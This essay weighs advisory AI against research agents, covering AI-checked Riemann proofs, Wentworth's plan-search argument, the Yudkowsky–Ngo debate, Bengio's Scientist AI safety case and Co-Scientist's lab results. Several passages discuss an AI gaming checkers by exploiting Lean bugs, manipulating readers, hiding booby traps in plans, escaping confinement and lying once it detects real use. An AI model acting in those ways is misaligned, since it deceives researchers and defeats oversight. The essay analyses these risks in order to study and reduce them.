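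People could therefore rely on the proof without trusting Claude or Alpöge, and without understanding it. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, that a proof should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. On that definition, mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet have a proof. The objection concerns one kind of knowledge and may not apply for long. In October, OpenAI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can lie. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have already made sense of that proof, and one called its implications "staggering".

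### Knowledge without action on the world

These results show that an AI can produce first-rate new knowledge without a laboratory, an equipment budget or any influence over events. Karnofsky's tool could in principle have displayed the same proofs.

The August system had more freedom than an advisory system, because it ran its own programs and downloaded papers. A person could have done both on request, but more slowly. The system ran 2,400 commands in a day and a half, or about one every 54 seconds. At five minutes each, they would have taken a person 200 hours, or five working weeks. It would take less of people's time to let the system run calculations on an isolated computer that already held the relevant papers. The system would still be an agent inside that computer, but it could only advise people outside it.

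Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case. Williams raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Mathematical results can also be checked easily and almost perfectly, whereas a well-argued theory of kidney scarring can still turn out to be wrong when it is first tested in mice.

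### Whether the reasoning was goal-directed

A finished proof contains almost no evidence about how its author reasoned. The same Lean file could come from a system trying to solve the problem, a fixed search program or a person. The August session provides more evidence, and in it Claude behaved as if it was pursuing a result. But Claude's developers had trained it with rewards, and Sumner had given it a goal and a scaffold for pursuing that goal. Its success shows that a system of this kind can do such work, but not that a system without goals would have failed.

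The proofs are also weak evidence about danger. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computers to improve its chances. After Alpöge's announcement, Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". A commenter on Gillen and Barnett's report argued, by contrast, that the report had been wrong to single out novel science as the dangerous task, because the AIs behind the proof had apparently behaved well and attempted nothing like a takeover.

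The commenter has a point, because the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was one of the report's own examples and the Riemann hypothesis is at least as hard. Gillen and Barnett's first two premises held, since the problem was specified by its outcome and full of unforeseen obstacles. Yet the pursuit seems to have stayed within mathematics. That fits the chess reply well, but it would also fit an AI that had wider goals but either had enough computing power for the task or couldn't have got more.

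Cases where the AI can succeed by cheating are more revealing. During 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in software, including the programs that check Lean proofs. An AI that aimed only at having its proof accepted might look for such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) describes this worry, which helped motivate one of the two checkers that have themselves been proved reliable. Breitner hadn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. This is slight evidence that the models aim at a proof and not merely at acceptance, although finding a usable bug may have been harder than it looked.

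Researchers could test the need for goals more directly by giving the same open problems and computing budget to two systems. One would be an agent like the August system. In the other, ordinary code would direct the search and use a model only to supply single steps and probabilities. Training would never have rewarded that model for solving a whole problem. If the second system did as well, research in mathematics wouldn't require a model that pursues goals in thought. If it did much worse, Byrnes's later view would look stronger.

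Even a good result for the second system would apply only partly to the kidney researchers' case. In mathematics, the code can call a proof checker to determine with certainty when to stop. With a theory of scarring, it would have no such check between laboratory results, so the model's own estimates would direct most of the search.

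## Plans that people carry out

Besides a theory of scarring, the kidney researchers might ask for a five-year plan to find a treatment, covering experiments, staff, money and what to do when something fails. This plan might be the most valuable thing an advisory system could give them, because they couldn't have written it themselves. That also makes it the hardest output to judge. A proof checker can't verify it, and people will have carried it out by the time the final results are in.

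### The argument from searching for plans

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues that the danger lies in the plans themselves, whatever produces them. Raemon recounts the argument in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022) as a lightly fictionalised conversation between the two of them. Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. The list has no goals and takes no actions. His argument about the list has five steps.

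1. There are enormously many possible plans, and only a tiny fraction would achieve a hard aim.
2. Most of those that would achieve it involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost any hard task.
3. Few of these plans respect human values, which are complicated and take a lot of information to specify.
4. A search that selects plans by whether they would work will therefore tend to return a harmful one.
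5. The harm comes from carrying out the plan, so it makes little difference whether a machine or a person does it.

To illustrate the third step with numbers, suppose that respecting human values means meeting 20 separate conditions, and that a plan has an even chance of meeting each one. About one in a million plans would meet them all, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. On these assumptions, 100 plans from an oracle would almost certainly include none that meet all 20 conditions, though Wentworth thinks many people expect perhaps half to be reasonable.

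But we can't tell which plans a search will return by counting the possible ones. A language model trained on human writing starts from the kinds of plan that people write, and most of those are ordinary. Suppose it drafts 10,000 plans, of which 100 involve a harmful grab for power and the rest are ordinary.

| | Easier aim | Harder aim |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plans that would work | 990 | 10 |
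| Harmful plans that would work | 20 | 10 |
| Harmful share of the working plans | 2% | 50% |

These figures are invented, but they show that the argument holds only if harmful plans work much more often than ordinary ones and their advantage grows as the aim gets harder. This is plausible when the main obstacle is other people, who might be bribed or overpowered, but less so when it is nature. Control over a drug regulator would help get a compound approved, but it wouldn't make the compound reduce scarring. Money and computers do help with problems in nature, but a kidney project can usually get enough of both through grants.

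### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

Karnofsky's tool scored every action on a list and displayed the best. In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky objected that no program can score every possible action for a hard problem. Even Google Maps doesn't compare all possible routes. People needed about 30 years and a cluster of computers to show that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's Cube from any position, although anyone can check a given solution by turning the cube. A planner that was better than people at such problems would have to invent new search methods, and its answers would depend on those methods as well as on the user's request.

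The display step is also harder than it sounds. A full explanation of why Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommended a pawn move would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, readers couldn't work out whether the protein would fold into the right shape. They would have to make the protein and measure it or, nowadays, use AlphaFold to predict its shape, which would mean relying on a second AI.

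The obvious remedy of having the program choose explanations that people will understand means that it chooses words for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a forum user, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will soon die and nothing can prevent it. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the prediction comes true, the disease is gone and the treatment costs nothing. A program that scored only the final outcome, and not whether the patient's beliefs were accurate, might instead tell the patient something false that led to a good result.

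A display that follows a fixed rule, such as a route drawn on a map, avoids both failures. But a fixed rule for displaying Deep Blue's search might print the whole search tree. For a complicated plan, designers may have to choose between an explanation that nobody can follow and one that a program has picked for its effect on the reader. Yudkowsky didn't rule out planning oracles for these reasons, but he thought that building a safe one would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

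### The exchange with Ngo

In September 2021, Yudkowsky debated the question in writing with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. Ngo proposed a system that makes much better plans than any person but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked how it would select the plans that people saw. He thought it made no obvious difference to safety whether a superintelligence sent DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or people read them first and retyped them into an email.

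Ngo then distinguished between two kinds of system. One works out what would achieve a goal in a hypothetical situation. The other chooses what to say to achieve its own goals in the situation it is actually in. Yudkowsky accepted that the first was a coherent idea and might be noticeably less dangerous. But he argued that anyone could give it the real world as its hypothetical situation, and a plan that would kill the hypothetical operators might kill the real ones too. He thought the danger came from "the work you're trying to do", whatever kind of system did it.

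The causal test shows that both had a point. Ngo's hypothetical planner wouldn't change its plans to get around the researchers if they began to ignore half of its advice. They could stop following a plan in its second year, and the planner wouldn't resist. But this helps only if the harm is slow and visible enough for them to notice it in time, and a plan could be disastrous from its first step.

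Ngo also wondered whether training could produce a system that spent 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that even 1% would be lethal if it was enough time to work out how to manipulate them. Ngo also suggested allowing only short plans without much detail. Yudkowsky answered that the danger depends on how hard a plan was to find. A one-line program that prints "go save the world" is safe, but its output is useless.

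Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who summarised the debate for a newsletter, agreed that plans with a very large impact need the kind of reasoning that worried Yudkowsky. But he was more optimistic, because a plan that people carry out can cause human extinction only if it is so complicated that they don't realise where it leads. Shah thought there was a real chance that leaving the action to people would protect them until AI was capable enough to help them prevent a catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought that plans powerful enough to prevent one would already be dangerous, even if people carried them out.

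### From chess to the galaxy

In a comment on Raemon's dialogue, Ngo asked what happens to Wentworth's argument if "cure cancer" is replaced by other tasks. He listed, in order, beating a grandmaster at chess, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the United States, solving AI alignment, and taking over the galaxy.

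The argument has the same structure each time, but it clearly fails for chess. Ngo guessed that it also failed for the poem and the Riemann hypothesis, and was willing to concede that it held for conquering the galaxy. So the argument needs something more to show that curing cancer is closer to conquering the galaxy than to winning at chess. His guess about the Riemann hypothesis looks right, since Claude apparently didn't try to gain power while working with Alpöge on the computer-checked proof of November 2026.

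One reply was that tasks are safer when they are easier and more isolated from the real world. Ngo asked why danger should begin at one particular level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. He thought people were a poor guide to AI, because evolution had shaped them to pursue goals among other people but hardly at all for abstract thought, which is why a simple chess program can beat them. The first AI able to cure cancer might be far better at science than at taking power. Ngo accepted that this would no longer be reassuring once AI was generally capable enough to take over without being especially suited to it.

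A chess engine searches only among moves on the board. Another commenter imagined an oracle without this limit, which looks for whatever plan is most likely to help a player beat a grandmaster. It tells the player to start by asking how the grandmaster's trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster concludes that the player knows about an affair and will reveal it, and tries to lose gracefully. Ngo replied that such tricks might improve the odds, but that a system could play very well without them. Selecting for very good play therefore needn't produce a system that uses them.

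Parts of the kidney plan can have options as clearly limited as the moves in chess. A program that searches only among molecules can't return a scheme to blackmail a regulator, though it could return a poison. The options for persuading three hospitals to share their records have no such limit, because almost anything might help.

Long plans are harder to limit. With ten options a month, there are 1,000 possible three-month plans and 10⁶⁰ possible five-year ones. dxu argues in *dxu's shortform* that when possible paths multiply like this, they become hard to constrain except through a much simpler description of where they lead. This seems too pessimistic about simple prohibitions. "Never lie to a patient" applies to a plan of any length, provided someone can recognise a lie in the plan.

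### Rewarding the plan or its results

Developers can also influence a planner through what they reward in training. Suppose they carry out its plans, wait for the results, and reward the plans that lead to a useful drug. Any step that contributed will get part of the reward, including one that gave the project control over the hospital's data, even if nobody understood why the plan included it.

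If experts instead grade each plan before anyone carries it out, it gets no higher grade for a hidden grab for power, because the experts can't credit an advantage they don't see. Developers also don't have to wait five years for each reward. This is an improvement, and it answers part of Wentworth's argument, because the training no longer selects plans by whether they would work.

The drawback is that grading a plan on how promising it looks rewards the AI for making plans look promising, a problem that long plans also posed for the counterfactual oracle. In the 2021 debate, Ngo predicted that Yudkowsky would raise this objection. Having an AI do the grading doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *jdp reviews iabied*, jdp points out that a grader has to know enough about a field to tell a good plan from one that merely looks good. Giving the AI a human perspective isn't enough if the plans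 are too advanced for people to judge.

The experts can judge much of a research plan, including whether an experiment has a control group, whether the budget adds up and whether a trial exposes patients to needless risk. A plan is hardest to judge when it relies on an idea that is new to them. In that case, the training helps only if the idea is easier to judge than it was to find.

### What people can check

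Some outputs are much easier to judge than to find. A formal proof is the extreme case, because a program can check all of it, whatever its author intended.

People can't approve a new drug by reading about it, but they can test it in stages: in cells, in animals, in a few dozen volunteers, and then in larger groups of patients. A mistake at one stage usually shows up at the next, before many people are at risk. Rare and slow effects are the main gap. If a compound causes liver failure in one patient in 3,000, a trial with 1,000 patients has a 72% chance of not seeing a single case:

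(2,999/3,000)^1,000 = 0.72.

Staged testing protects better against error than against deception. An adviser trying to cause harm could look for compounds whose dangers trials miss, whereas a mistaken adviser would recommend such a compound only by bad luck.

Other flaws appear only after people have put a design to use. In one thought experiment, someone asks an AI for a cheap, simple fusion power generator and gets a design that works, but people later discover that the generator is easy to turn into a bomb. Tests of its power output would not have revealed this. The AI did what it was asked to do, and the fault was in the request.

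A comment on the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky considers a plan for nanobots, machines built at the scale of molecules. The AI might hand over a booby trap that looks like such a plan. Perhaps people could thoroughly understand a real plan once they saw it, even though they could never have invented it, but the commenter doubted that they could confidently tell it from a trap. Without that confidence, they would have to know that the AI was actually trying to produce what they wanted, which checking the plan was supposed to make unnecessary.

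Yudkowsky commented that a design for nanobots might consist of megabytes of instructions for putting trillions of atoms in place, and that no person could check what all of them were for. He added that checking would not help if an AI broke out of its confinement before there was a finished plan to inspect.

The need for trial and error may offer some protection. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that a superintelligence would be unlikely to get a completely new kind of nanobot right in one attempt. If so, people would handle many failed prototypes before one worked, and could study what each part did. This would make it harder for the AI to hide a trap, although a careful, deceptive AI could leave the trap out until the final version.

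### When events surprise the plan

Even when a plan is honest and well made, something unforeseen will probably happen as people carry it out. Suppose the kidney plan has 40 steps, each with a 98% chance of turning out as planned. The chance that all of them do is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%.

A plan with instructions for every possible surprise would soon become impossibly long. Twenty experiments with three possible results each could turn out in 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways. Researchers also often have to rethink their theory after a strange result, and whoever wrote a complete plan would have to do this rethinking in advance, for billions of outcomes that never happen.

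A commenter replying to Raemon's dialogue described a mind that can reason as a way of compressing plans. "Do some science and digest the actual results" is a very short instruction, but someone has to interpret the results. The commenter thought an oracle asked for a plan in a large and chaotic world could therefore give only four kinds of answer.

1. It found no plan.
2. It ran out of time or memory.
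3. It has a plan, which involves running a reasoning system as events unfold.
4. It needs to see new observations as they come in, and will recommend one action at a time, usually without people being able to tell what the action is for.

The first two answers are useless. The third requires people to make sure that the reasoning system is safe. The fourth requires them to make sure that the oracle itself is safe, and calling it an oracle only gives them false comfort. The commenter allowed that curing cancer might not be chaotic enough for this to apply, because a huge amount of fast trial and error might be sufficient.

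The third answer is less worrying if the reasoning system is a group of people. The kidney researchers could take a plan that sets out priorities and explains the ideas behind them, and adapt it themselves when an experiment fails. It is uncertain how far this could go. Other commenters debated whether a book by a superintelligence could teach a chess beginner to beat the world's best player. One thought the book might introduce a hundred new concepts, each making positions easier to understand. Another expected that the beginner would still calculate too slowly and blunder too often. The researchers are better placed than the beginner because they already know their field and have weeks to think about each step.

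For much of a long project, though, the researchers would probably keep going back to the adviser, which is the fourth answer. Its recommendations can be easy to understand, such as "Test dose 512 next", and the result soon shows whether the accompanying prediction was right. The researchers can also stop at any point. But they would be judging each step separately, so they could miss a harmful plan made up of individually harmless steps.

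An ongoing exchange also gives the adviser information that the author of a fixed plan never gets. By the third year, it has seen which recommendations the researchers followed, which they refused, and how it had worded each one. An adviser that chose its answers for their effects could use this information to get its next proposal accepted. To rely on the adviser for five years, the researchers would need to know that its training had given it no reason to do this.

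## Scientist AI: a design for a predictor without goals

Scientist AI is the most developed attempt to give researchers that assurance. Its designers want to train an AI that has no preference about what people do with its answers, and to show that a hidden preference is very unlikely to arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal describes a *world model* that generates theories to explain data and an *inference machine* that uses the theories to answer questions. Their 2026 safety case instead describes a Predictor that estimates probabilities, an Explainer that suggests hidden causes, and a scaffold that selects what to publish, using a guardrail that can withhold an answer.

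Suppose the kidney researchers ask this system whether a certain compound, K, reduces scarring in mice.

### Keeping claims apart from facts

The sources on K include a press release in which the manufacturer claims that K reduces kidney scarring, and measurements from the researchers' own laboratory. An ordinary language model would learn from both texts as they stand. In Scientist AI, an automatic process first rewrites the press release as a *communication act*, such as "The manufacturer stated in March 2025 that K reduces kidney scarring." That sentence is true even if K does not reduce scarring. A measurement enters the training data as plain fact, such as "Scars covered 14% of the kidney sample from mouse 31."

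Bengio and his co-authors call this process *contextualisation*. They reserve the factual form for direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements, and attach a source and date to almost everything else. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) says that even claims in a scientific paper should count as communication acts.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the benefit with an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would start repeating the claims, whereas a model trained on the rewritten text would only learn more about the people who make them. The rewriting also lets researchers ask whether K works, rather than what somebody would write about K. But the process has to sort its sources correctly. If it mistook a faked instrument file for a real measurement,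 the Predictor would learn the faked data as fact.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

The Predictor should believe the press release only as far as the evidence warrants. Suppose one in ten compounds like K reduces scarring, and the manufacturer would have issued the press release with probability 0.9 if K worked and 0.3 if it didn't. Bayes' rule then gives

P(K works | press release) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.25.

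Fifty websites that copied the press release add almost no evidence, because they would have copied it whether or not K works. The laboratory's measurements are better evidence. If they are four times as likely when K works as when it doesn't, they raise the probability that K works to 0.57.

The probability that results from updating on all the data is the *Bayesian posterior*. The full version covers every theory that could explain the records, and each extra bit in a theory's description halves its initial probability. Nobody can calculate this exactly, so the Predictor, a neural network, approximates it. If P_n is the posterior after *n* records, the Predictor's answer Q(*y* | *x*) is its estimate of P_n(*y* | *x*), the probability of statement *y* in context *x*. Training minimises a score, J(Q), that is zero only when Q matches P_n on every question. The developers would start from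 a network with random weights, because an existing language model has already learned to imitate people.

Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor *honest* if its answers depend on the data and the starting assumptions and not on their consequences, so an honest answer can still be wrong.

A neural network's immediate answer may overlook something, so the Explainer proposes hidden causes for the Predictor to consider. For K, it might suggest that the untreated mice in the laboratory's study were older, which could have given them more scars. The Predictor puts the probability of this at 0.3. If it's true, the measurements are no evidence for K and the probability that K works is still 0.25. If it's false, the probability is 0.57. The weighted average is

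0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.57 = 0.47.

A perfect Predictor would have given 0.47 at once, but an imperfect one gets closer to that number by working through explanations, which the researchers can read. Here they could look up the ages of the mice.

Outside mathematics and the sciences, few training records would be in the factual form, so the Predictor might never learn to answer questions put that way. Bengio and his co-authors therefore also require the Explainer, during training, to include the truth of every reported claim among the possible causes of the report. To explain the press release, the Predictor has to estimate how likely it is that K works, and how likely other causes are, such as the manufacturer's need for investors.

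### The guardrail

Before the scaffold publishes 0.47, it queries the Predictor about harm. People must first define a harmful event, H, such as a patient dying from a drug that the project recommended. The guardrail applies the log-odds check from the bank example and blocks the answer if publishing it would raise the log-odds of H by a threshold α or more.

Small increases can add up. Suppose α is 0.5 and publishing an answer raises the probability of H from 0.1% to 0.15%. The log-odds rise by about 0.41, which is below α, so the answer can be published. Ten such increases in the log-odds would raise the probability of H above 5%. The safety case therefore has a second limit, A_safe, on the total increase from all the answers. Keeping each increase below α doesn't guarantee that the total stays below A_safe, and the designers of each deployment are responsible for showing that it does.

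The guardrail is also based on the assumption that withholding an answer is safe, which may be false when a doctor has only an hour to treat an overdose of K.

### Consequence-invariant training

Training is *consequence-invariant* if it never rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor based on what its answers cause after people use them. This condition covers effects that developers observe, predict or want, and it applies to the score, the updates to the network and the choice between saved versions.

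Developers may still train the Predictor to forecast the effects of publishing an answer about K. But they must use fixed data to choose between versions, and must not favour a version even because its forecasts proved most accurate after release. It would be unusual for a company competing for customers to follow this rule.

Bengio and his co-authors also give a mathematical definition. Imagine swapping possible futures that the starting assumptions treat as equally likely, while leaving the past unchanged. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if every such swap σ leaves its answers the same:

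Q(*y* | *x*) = Q(σ*y* | σ*x*).

In their example, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line, and published forecasts are self-fulfilling within limits. If the Predictor gives a 0.75 probability of a step to the right, that becomes the actual probability. A Predictor with the goal of moving the marker to +5 could forecast 0.75 whenever the marker was to the left of +5, and 0.25 whenever it was to the right. Every forecast would be correct, and the marker would drift to +5.

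Swapping left and right rules this out. The forecast for a step to the right from position *z* must equal the forecast for a step to the left from −*z*, so at 0 both must be 0.5. The Predictor that steers towards +5 forecasts 0.75 for a step to the right from 0, so it fails the test. However, a Predictor that steers towards 0 from both sides passes, because swapping left and right leaves its forecasts unchanged. The definition therefore rules out only preferences between futures that some swap exchanges.

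Bengio and his co-authors prove that the exact posterior is invariant in this sense. A partly trained network won't be, because its errors will be lopsided. They therefore apply the requirement to the training process, which must treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. They acknowledge that this is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and that exactly how the plain rule relates to the mathematical one still needs work.

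### The 2026 bound

Even if the exact posterior is harmless, developers will have to stop training before they reach it, and a dangerous network might turn up on the way. The safety case counts a Predictor as dangerous if its answers, after passing through the guardrail, raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe compared with withholding everything. Its main theorem is that at every step of training,

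P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The definitions of the two factors group all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their score J, so that those in a band are about equally far from the posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when training starts from random networks. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction in any band.

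If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band (R_shell), and training can raise that fraction at most a thousandfold (C_bad), the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could raise it a billionfold, the bound would be 1, which is useless. The bound holds because the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, so the average over all the bands can't be higher.

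The difficult part is showing that both factors are small.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The bound holds if training multiplies the dangerous fraction by at most C_bad | Proved |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| R_shell is small for the harms that matter | Argued, but not established for any specific harm |
| C_bad is small | Argued from consequence-invariant training |
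| With enough computing, the Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
| Statements keep their intended meaning | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| The exact posterior is safe enough behind the guardrail | Assumed, and needs checking for each use |

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and his co-authors imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to wrongly judge as safe 100 replies to each user. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction of Predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000.

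Errors in a neural network are often not independent. A Predictor that wrongly learned that gentle-sounding replies are harmless could make all 10,000 errors from that one mistake. The authors call their figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't require errors to be independent. They also acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if errors about harm barely affected the score. To reduce this risk, they require a minimum share of the training questions to be about harm.

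Training could produce a dangerous Predictor even if such Predictors are very rare, as Bengio's example from Go shows. If one move in a hundred is good and a game takes a hundred moves, random play finds a winning sequence with probability 10^−200. Yet training produces programs that win reliably, because it rewards winning. So the argument also requires C_bad to be small, and consequence-invariant training is meant to ensure this by never rewarding the dangerous behaviour. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident if they shared some feature that it does reward.

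Nobody can calculate either factor directly. Researchers could look for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

### Where the agency goes

In Appendix C.1 of the safety case, Bengio and his co-authors address the objection that a competitive AI has to act, because it must run experiments, look things up and adapt to what it finds. They reply that the whole system can do all this while the Predictor still has no goals. People, or code that people can read and audit, can carry out the actions.

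They set conditions for using tools such as databases and simulations. A search must make the answer to the current question more accurate, and its results may enter the Predictor only as information. New documents must go through contextualisation first. If developers train a component to choose the searches, they should reward it for improving J and not for effects on the outside world.

For the kidney researchers, the system remains advisory if laboratory staff decide which tests to run, but not if the scaffold orders them from a robotic laboratory. The authors accept that a system may be agentic even if its Predictor isn't. Their reply therefore moves the agency out of the Predictor, but doesn't ensure that people make the decisions. The move is still worthwhile because people can audit code.

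This advantage shrinks when the component that makes the choices is a neural network. The Explainer chooses which causes to consider, and the 2025 proposal used another network to generate experiments. Nobody can audit these networks line by line. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the idea generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as a neutral estimator judges them. They compare this to a trustworthy verifier checking the work of an untrusted prover. But unlike a proof checker, which is almost never wrong, the Predictor will make mistakes about kidneys, and a generator trained to get its proposals approved might learn to exploit those mistakes.

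Research with Scientist AI also depends on people, or on added components, to keep it going. If two theories fit the data equally well, Fornasiere and his co-authors explain, Scientist AI averages over both and has no drive to settle the matter by experiment. Bengio likewise compares it to a theoretical scientist, whose predictions other people can use to plan experiments.

Appendix C.1 doesn't show that this arrangement can match an agent that learns directly from its own experiments. Training the Predictor that way would reward it for the consequences of its outputs, so LawZero would have to give up the safety argument to use this method to catch up with a more capable rival.

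### What the safety case leaves out

The safety case addresses only the danger that the Predictor develops hidden goals, not deliberate misuse. Someone planning a poisoning could ask which relatives of K destroy kidneys, and an honest answer would help them. The guardrail might block that answer, but a person with full access could remove the guardrail. For a public version, Fornasiere and his co-authors suggest allowing only questions in the factual form and banning questions about what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make a drug.

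The theorem also doesn't cover honest errors. If K has a rare, fatal side effect and the data contain no sign of it, even the exact posterior will assign K a low risk. Because the theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, this Predictor would count as safe.

Agents built on the Predictor need a separate safety case, as do groups of interacting Predictors. The argument also doesn't apply if someone has deliberately chosen the training data or starting assumptions so that honest predictions lead to harm.

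### Objections

One critic of the 2025 proposal pointed out that an AI asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an agent to do it. Bengio and his co-authors had warned that asking for action plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents. Picking the plans most likely to succeed resembles maximising a reward, and an AI is more likely to look for loopholes in the safety rules when a goal is hard to reach safely. As a partial answer, they suggested asking the AI about a hypothetical world in which its output has no effect. This removes a reason to manipulate the reader but doesn't make the plan safe to carry out, so the guardrail has to provide most of the protection.

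Another critic objected that predictions about such a world would be less accurate in the real world, which is also the drawback of the counterfactual oracle. The 2026 version largely addresses this objection by treating publication as an intervention.

Critics also doubt that ordinary language is precise enough. "K reduces scarring" could mean by 5% or by half, in mice or in people, so it may have no single correct probability. The reply is that the Predictor should treat the ambiguity as uncertainty, and that each statement gets its meaning from many paraphrases, translations and measurements that must be consistent with each other. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might be hardest, he named the risk of the meaning of these hidden statements drifting. He had arguments that it shouldn't happen but couldn't rule it out.

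A related problem is *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting an AI to report what it has learned. The Predictor might represent somewhere in its network that K is toxic but never report it. Bengio claims only a partial solution. He argues that, with enough data and computing power, people can trust the system's high-confidence statements, though it may still fail to report something it has learned.

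Most questions about harm have no certain answer, so he suggests asking about the probability of harm instead. Whether the posterior probability that K will harm a patient lies between 0.01 and 0.02, for example, is a mathematical question with a definite answer. The researchers could then reject any compound unless the system is confident that its probability of harm is low enough. This would be safe, but they might have to reject most new compounds.

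Perhaps the most serious worry is that training for accuracy could still produce a network with goals of its own, which answers accurately only until lying becomes useful. Bengio and his co-authors reply that such a network would have to keep giving coordinated false answers about harm, which would worsen its score, and that its reasons might show up in the Explainer's output. But a network that lied only when it recognised real use would lower its training score very little. The main protection would then be the rarity of such networks, so the argument again depends on the two unproven factors.

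### What LawZero has built and tested

LawZero's list of its research includes an experiment relevant to whether a network could recognise real use. The researchers disturbed a language model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by blanking out some values (dropout) or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Some developers use dropout during training but not afterwards, so a model that notices it might be able to distinguish training from use.

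The experiment used existing language models, not a Scientist AI. The published work on the design itself is mostly theory. The 2026 safety case lists what contextualisation has to achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. It cites a 2022 program by Tristan Deleu and others as an early implementation of the kind of training the design needs. That program learns a probability distribution over causal structures. In March 2026, Fornasiere and his co-authors wrote that the work was under way and that they were testing each component at increasing scales.

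The safety case also proposes tests of its assumptions. Researchers could ask about K in the factual form and then as a claim that someone made, and check that the Predictor treats the two differently. They could also paraphrase or translate the question to see whether the answer stays the same. A cheaper experiment would retrain an existing language model on contextualised data and compare its safety and reasoning with the original's. The existing model would already have learned to imitate people, so good results would only partly support the full design.

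LawZero's short-term plan is more modest. In 2025, Bengio and his co-authors proposed adapting an existing language model into a guardrail that estimates the risk of other AI systems' actions. LawZero's research has since moved towards systems that also act. When it released the safety case in July 2026, it described agentic extensions of Scientist AI as a current research direction.

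## What research systems have done as advisers and as agents

LawZero hasn't yet published results from a complete Scientist AI, so nobody can compare it with a research agent. But other groups have built systems that propose experiments for people to do, and some that also do the experiments themselves. Their makers call almost all of them agents or AI scientists, so the names are little help in working out who decides what. We can learn more by asking who chose the question in each project, who designed the work, who carried it out and who read the results.

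### Hypotheses for scientists to test

Google's Co-Scientist is close to a pure adviser. A scientist describes a research goal and any constraints in ordinary language, and gets back a ranked list of hypotheses and proposed experiments. Different copies of Google's Gemini model generate hypotheses from the literature, criticise them, and combine or rewrite the best. A tournament then compares hypotheses in pairs and gives each an Elo rating, as in chess. The system directs its own web searches, but only scientists can test what it proposes.

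In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), the ratings of the system's outputs rose steadily as it spent longer on each of 203 research goals, but the system gave those ratings itself. When experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three general-purpose models on 11 goals, Co-Scientist came first, but its average rank of 2.36 was only slightly better than the 2.5 that four equally good systems would each average.

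The laboratory tests are better evidence. In one set, oncologists chose five of the system's 30 highest-ranked suggestions for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells, but earlier research had already given some reason to expect this.

The researchers then asked Co-Scientist for drugs that nobody had tried against the disease, even in the laboratory. Experts picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It took 10 nanomoles per litre to halve the growth of one type of leukaemia cell, compared with 180 for a control line of non-leukaemia cells. But two other types of leukaemia cell needed 870 and 1,750, so a dose high enough to halve their growth would do even more harm to the control cells. Co-Scientist also suggested seven combinations of drugs. In five of them, the drugs worked better together than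 separately in one type of leukaemia cell. Three combinations did so in another type, but only two did so in both.

These tests didn't compare the system's suggestions with drugs that oncologists had picked without it. Cancer drugs often kill cancer cells in a dish, so some drugs picked that way would probably have worked too. The oncologists also chose which suggestions to test, so part of the success may be due to them.

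In another test, closer to the kidney researchers' problem, Co-Scientist looked for new ways to treat liver scarring. Experts selected three of its top-ranked targets, all involved in switching genes on and off. Drugs against two of the three reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, was already approved to treat cancer.

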